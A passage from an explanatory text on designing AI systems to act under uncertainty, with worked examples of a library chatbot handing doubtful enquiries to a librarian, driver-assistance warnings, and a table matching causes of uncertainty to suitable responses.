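| 0.95 confidence | 0.40 | 0.32 | System A |
| 0.70 confidence | −0.60 | 0.32 | Librarian |
| 0.50 confidence | −1.00 | 0.32 | Librarian |

System A earns 240 points by answering the 600 enquiries it is most confident about, and the librarian earns another 128 on the other 400, for a total of 368. If System A abstained on those 400 instead, the total would be 240. These figures assume that the librarian finds all the enquiries equally easy. The ones System A is unsure about may be harder for people too, so the tester should measure the librarian's accuracy on the enquiries that would be handed over.

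The librarian also needs enough time to answer. If the library can pay for only 100 answers a day and System A hands over 400 questions, most people will wait. The library could raise the threshold for handing questions over, accept more "I don't know" replies, or prioritize the questions where an error would do the most harm.

Time is even more limited in a car. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 30 metres every second. A warning one second before impact hands control to the driver but leaves them almost no chance to use it. A driver-assistance system that can't see well enough should therefore warn the driver early and slow the car while they take over.

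### Matching the response to the cause

The best response depends on why the system is unsure, and a single confidence number doesn't show the reason. The checks on inputs, memory and recall can help find it.

| Cause | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The photograph of a rash did not upload | Ask for the photograph again |
| Ambiguous question | The town has two libraries | Ask which one the visitor means |
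| Missing fact | The weights hold last year's timetable | Look up the current timetable |
| Fact that the model can't recall | It names the wrong club for a band's first gig | Allow more reasoning, or look it up |
| Doubtful saved note | "Dentist in Leeds" is marked as a guess | Ask the user before booking a train |
| Unfamiliar case | A classifier of pets receives a toaster | Hand over to a person |
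| Chance | The result of a future coin toss | Give the probability |

Looking up a fact is especially useful if it appeared only once in the training text, since a language model is bound to get many such facts wrong when it answers from its weights. But a retrieved page can also be out of date. If the search finds nothing, the chatbot should ask or abstain instead of giving its original guess.

For the library's chatbot, the decision could go as follows:

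1. Ordinary software checks that every expected file has arrived. If not, it asks for the file and stops there.
2. If the enquiry concerns something that changes, such as opening hours, the program looks it up, even if the model is confident.
3. The model answers, and the program estimates the answer's chance of being right, using a method tested on similar enquiries.
4. If the estimate is above the threshold for that kind of enquiry, the visitor gets the answer.
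5. If not, the program asks a question that could settle the matter, or hands the enquiry to a librarian.

The second step doesn't depend on confidence, because the model may be certain of last year's timetable.

Handing doubtful cases to the librarian doesn't remove confident errors. System A in the example still gives 90 wrong answers at 0.95 confidence, so the library should also audit a random sample of the confident answers and use the errors it finds to correct the threshold.
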